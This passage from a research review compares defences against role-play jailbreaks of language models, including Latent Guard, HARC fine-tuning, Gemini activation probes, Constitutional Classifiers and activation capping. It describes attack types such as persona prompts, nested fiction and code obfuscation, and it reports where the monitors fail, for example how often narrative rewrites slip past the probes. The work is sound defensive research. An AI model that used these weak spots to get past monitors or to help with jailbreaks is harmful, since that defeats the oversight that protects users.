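Even if the result is clear, the question may have prompted the model to assess the request for the first time. Steering helps by testing whether the answer depends on activations the model computed before the question.

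A search of preprints found no experiment that asks the inversion question inside a role-play frame.

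## What each view implies for defences, and how the defences performed

If a framed request still produces a strong harmfulness signal, developers could use a monitor to detect the signal and block the request, or further train the model to refuse more reliably when the signal is present.

If role-play framing lowers harm recognition, a monitor that reads the request would miss the same prompts that get past refusal. The developer would have to train recognition on framed requests or check the answer as the model writes it. If the persona drives compliance, the developer would instead keep the model close to its default assistant persona.

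| View | Defence | Where the defence should struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened refusal | read the harmfulness signal on the request, or train the model to refuse when it is present | frames that lower the signal |
| Lowered recognition | train recognition on framed requests, or check the answer | frames unlike those in training, for the first option |
| Persona signal | keep activations near the default assistant persona | frames with no character, or with one close to the assistant |

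A defence can work even if the view behind it is wrong. The steering experiments showed that a general push towards refusal stops many jailbreaks but also makes the model decline harmless requests.

### Latent Guard: reading the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into Latent Guard, the most direct application of the weakened-refusal view. They computed the two cluster centres at each layer from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Latent Guard flags any new prompt whose score, averaged over the layers, is above zero.

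Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the prompt's cosine similarities to the harmful and harmless centres are 0.8 and 0.6, and in the second they are 0.5 and 0.6. The differences are 0.2 and −0.1, which average 0.05, so Latent Guard flags the prompt. The model already computes the activations used in this check while it reads the prompt, so the check needs no second model and finishes before the answer begins.

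The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. The jailbreak prompts had all succeeded on the model named in the column.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
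| Adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Plain harmful request that the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless request that the model declined | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in most comparisons, most clearly on persuasive rewrites and on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. On templates, the type closest to role-play, it caught every prompt on the Llama models but did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on Qwen2.

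The Qwen2 figure counts against the weakened-refusal view as a general rule. If harm recognition always survived this kind of framing, the score should have stayed above zero on Qwen2 too. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that works on one model will work on another of similar size.

The figure does not show that the templates lowered recognition, because many of the plain harmful requests that Qwen2 answered also score as harmless. The columns also contain different prompts. Llama Guard 3 reads only the text and would score a given prompt the same whichever chat model received it, so the differences in its accuracy on templates, from 50.0 to 91.4% across the columns, come from the prompts. The templates that succeeded on Qwen2 may involve kinds of harm that Latent Guard's 100 harmful examples cover poorly.

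A second test supports this explanation. On a set of harmful texts from OpenAI in eight categories, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught only 20.0 to 50.9% of the texts in each category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples from a category, such as 50, it caught 83.3 to 94.7%. The activations evidently carried information that the original centres did not capture. These figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't measure how many harmless texts on the same subjects the updated detector would flag.

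False alarms also matter when interpreting the perfect template scores. The test contained no harmless requests inside templates, so a detector that flagged every template would have scored 100%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, the Llama 2 version flagged nearly two thirds of the safe messages.

If harmless requests in the same templates scored below zero, the Llama results would count against the lowered-recognition view but would not distinguish between the other two. If a persona overrides refusal without changing harm recognition, Latent Guard should work just as well.

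### HARC: training the two signals together

The name *HARC* stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a way of fine-tuning a model so that harm recognition and refusal rise together. In the *HARC* paper, p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions for the prompt. For a harmful prompt, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

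L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref), with m = 0.5

Each term is zero once its cosine reaches 0.5. Suppose a prompt has p_harm = 0.5 and p_ref = 0.1, roughly the pattern that persona prompts showed on Llama. The loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. If the values are −0.1 and 0.5, the loss is 0.6 + 0 and training raises the harmfulness signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive value:

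L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The researchers apply the same terms to the start of the reply, with the response directions, because a model may register harm there that it missed in the prompt. Two further terms complete the objective:

L_total = L_prompt + L_reply + 10 · L_KL + L_CE

L_KL measures how far the tuned model's next-word predictions have moved from the original model's on harmless conversations, and it is weighted heavily to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. L_CE trains the model to write a refusal to harmful requests. The method changes only a small set of added weights, about 1% of the parameters on Llama 3.1 8B, and recomputes the directions every 200 steps because training moves them.

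Despite the name, no term in the loss links the harm-recognition signal to the refusal signal. Each term raises its own signal on harmful prompts, and the researchers describe the coupling as an indirect result of repeated training. The cosine similarity between the two directions did rise in the layers they trained. But the objective strengthens both harm recognition and refusal, so it addresses the problem whether role-play lowers recognition or weakens refusal.

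### What HARC achieved against nested fiction and code

The reported "attack success rate" is an average of graded scores, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A judge model rates each reply from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and the reported figure is (mean − 1) / 4, so a value of 0.43 corresponds to a mean rating of 2.72.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B first and Qwen2.5 7B second. The mean covers automated rewriting (PAIR), persuasive rewriting, nested fiction (DeepInception) and code obfuscation (CodeAttack). The last column is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

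| Method | Mean attack score | Nested fiction | Code obfuscation | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 / 0.632 | 0.245 / 0.637 | 0.350 / 0.417 | 0.109 / 0.091 |
| Fine-tuning on written refusals | 0.157 / 0.257 | 0.090 / 0.090 | 0.455 / 0.505 | 0.239 / 0.339 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.067 / 0.324 | 0.035 / 0.157 | 0.157 / 0.397 | 0.488 / 0.165 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 / 0.509 | 0.052 / 0.647 | 0.277 / 0.392 | 0.113 / 0.057 |
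| RepBend | 0.078 / 0.019 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.295 / 0.025 | 0.878 / 1.000 |
| Conditional refusal steering (CAST) | 0.355 / 0.589 | 0.215 / 0.570 | 0.343 / 0.402 | 0.283 / 0.126 |
| HARC | 0.092 / 0.133 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.290 / 0.340 | 0.035 / 0.026 |

DPO trains a model to prefer a safe reply over an unsafe one. Circuit Breakers and RepBend train a model to change its activations on harmful inputs. CAST adds a refusal vector at run time when the prompt meets a condition.

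HARC cut the nested-fiction score to 0.010 on both models and refused fewer harmless questions than the original models did. General ability stayed about the same, with an average over five benchmarks of 0.670 against 0.668 on Llama and 0.717 against 0.714 on Qwen. Low attack scores alone are a poor measure of a defence, because RepBend got lower scores than HARC by refusing almost everything, including every harmless question on Qwen.

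HARC's advantage is clearer on Qwen than on Llama, where Circuit Breakers nearly matched HARC's mean attack score and refused harmless questions about as often as the original model. On a second over-refusal benchmark, HARC refused slightly more than the original Llama (0.081 against 0.074). On the larger Qwen2.5 72B, HARC lowered the mean attack score from 0.523 to 0.148 but raised refusals on the same benchmark from 0.027 to 0.148.

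Code obfuscation improved much less, from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. The training corpus may explain this better than the researchers' suggestion that the activations for these prompts lie almost at right angles to both directions, so the loss has little effect on them. The formula does not support that suggestion, since a cosine changes fastest when the two vectors are at right angles. The corpus contained no prompts from any of the four attack sets, so every gain had to carry over from other harmful requests. Gains carried over to nested fiction, perhaps because those prompts produce activations closer to those of plain harmful requests, but mostly did not carry over to code.

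Fine-tuning on written refusals, without any term for harmfulness or refusal activations, lowered the nested fiction score to 0.090 on both models, so much of the gain there did not require the directions. HARC lowered the score further, with far fewer refusals of harmless questions.

The researchers also trained versions with only the prompt terms or only the reply terms. The full version did worst of the three on code obfuscation, although it should have done best if harm hidden in the prompt has to be caught in the reply. On Llama, the full version scored 0.290, the prompt-only version 0.270 and the reply-only version 0.220, where higher is worse. On Qwen, the scores were 0.340, 0.270 and 0.330 respectively. The comparison left out nested fiction, so how much each set of terms helps against role-play is unknown.

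The attack results also leave out persona prompts. After training, activations for DAN prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, which suggests that the model would refuse them, but the main results don't include its answers to them.

The weakened-refusal view predicts HARC's success, but so does the lowered-recognition view, since training raised the harmfulness signal. The result also fits the persona-signal view if stronger refusal can outweigh the character. It could favour one view only if the researchers had raised refusal alone in one model and harm recognition alone in another, then compared the two on the same role-play prompts.

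### Probes on the request in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind developed at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on versions of Gemini available to users.

The selected probe passes each prompt token's activation at a middle layer through a small network, which gives the token a score and a weight. It takes a weighted average of the scores over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage can raise the result even in a very long prompt. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before the model answers.

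The table gives error rates, in per cent, for the probe and for Gemini models that read the same prompts and classify them in words.

| Prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.58 | 8.58 | 16.01 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41 | 8.74 | 10.64 |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 42.46 | 20.65 | 33.87 |
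| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71 | 14.09 | 6.71 |

The narrative rewrites are the closest of these to role-play. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story-like prompt, and an automated check confirmed that the reply was harmful, which guards against including rewrites that had become harmless. The probe missed 42.46% of these rewrites, about five times its miss rate on plain attacks. The main results have no separate category for prompts that assign a persona.

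This is consistent with the lowered-recognition view, but a probe that partly tracks the phrasing of attacks would show the same gap even if the model still recognised the harm. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the misses, because the known jailbreaks were also absent from the probe's training data and it caught nearly all of them. Those jailbreaks, however, apply a fixed change to a request, such as adding text to it, while the rewrites replace its wording. The two Gemini classifiers also missed more of the narratives than of the plain attacks, so the narratives were harder to judge from the text too.

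A probe's results also depend on its threshold. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. Another of their probes missed only 3.94% of the narratives, but it flagged 44% of harmless long coding prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Some information about harm therefore seems to remain in the narratives, though this probe could not separate it from harmless discussion of security.

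The probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model that reads the same prompts. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. Someone who designs prompts against a particular monitor can often evade it, and the researchers report that their techniques did little to reduce the success of such attacks.

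They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work on new kinds of prompt. This fits the remedy that follows from the lowered-recognition view. Neither these results nor those of Bosco and Srinivasan, whose probe was trained on data that included jailbreak templates, show how well a probe trained on some characters and scenes would work on new ones.

Probes can also become less reliable when the model is later changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites work by Das and Fioretto, who applied probes trained on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version. Accuracy fell at most layers, and they advised developers to retrain probes after fine-tuning and recalibrate them after model updates. For the same change of model, the newer paper found that the false-alarm rate at the old threshold stayed within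 a factor of two, so how much a probe degrades depends on the measure used. A developer who combined HARC with a harmfulness probe would have to refit the probe, since HARC deliberately changes the activations that the probe reads.

### Checking the answer while the model writes it

A monitor that reads the model's answer can work even when the request doesn't look harmful. Anthropic has developed this approach for its Claude models, mainly to stop them from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the preceding conversation.

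Paid testers looked for jailbreaks in both designs. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries and the new one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the new design had only two cases, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

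The later version adds linear probes on the model's own activations. At each token t of the answer, the probe averages its raw scores over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ (W · ψ_{t−k} + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

Here ψ is the activation on a token, and W and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. A positive average indicates harmful content. With M = 4 and token scores of −3, −3, 6 and −3, the average is −0.75, so one high-scoring token does not trigger the probe, but a run of high scores would.

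This probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single attack that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

Participants could use any strategy, so some probably tried role-play, but the headline results don't separate it from other methods. It is still unknown whether fictional framing makes this system miss more harmful content.

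The output check should work on all three views, because a harmful answer contains the harmful material whether the model failed to recognise the request, failed to refuse it or answered in character. Its success is therefore very little evidence about which view is right. It also suits fiction better than a monitor on the request, because similar prompts can produce a villain's threatening speech or a villain's working instructions, and the difference is plain once the model has written them.

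### Activation capping: staying near the assistant persona

Lu and colleagues tested the defence that follows from the persona-signal view, activation capping along the Assistant Axis. At selected layers, it changes each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection h · v is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum of h · v − τ and 0 is −3, so the method adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation does not change. Capping changes only activations below the limit, unlike ordinary steering, which shifts every activation by the same amount.

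They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections across the answers they had collected to map the characters, and report that this is close to the default assistant's average projection. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at middle to late depths.

The best settings cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few of the scores. Without a cap, most answers to these prompts were harmful, so a 60% cut would still leave at least a quarter of them harmful. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings on the same prompts and benchmarks that they report, which would somewhat inflate the results.

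In one test conversation, the user cast Qwen as a broker of illegal financial information. Qwen's projection dropped, and it answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the projection returned to the assistant's usual range. Qwen then refused a harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although the persona prompt was still in the conversation. With capping, Qwen kept the role from the start but redirected the questions to legal alternatives or declined them.

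This fits the persona-signal view well, since the model's willingness to answer changed along with its position on the axis. But it is one conversation, and the harmful question at the end differed from those at the start. Lu and colleagues' main experiments also did not measure the harmfulness or refusal signals under the cap, so capping could work by restoring either one. The other two views would then also predict that capping works, provided that leaving the assistant persona lowers the relevant signal. As with steering along the axis, the redirected answers suggest that capping does more than add refusal.

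The cap can miss characters that are close to the assistant. For instance, it would probably seldom act on the professional roles in Chowdhury and colleagues' frames. A developer would also need one of the other defences for such frames, and Bosco and Srinivasan's joint steering results suggest that combining persona and refusal edits can do more than either alone.

The benchmarks also don't test whether the model can still play a harmless character, which is the ability that capping is most likely to harm. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular voice move a model away from the assistant end, so a cap strict enough to stop a dangerous persona may also keep the model from playing a fictional ghost or pirate convincingly.
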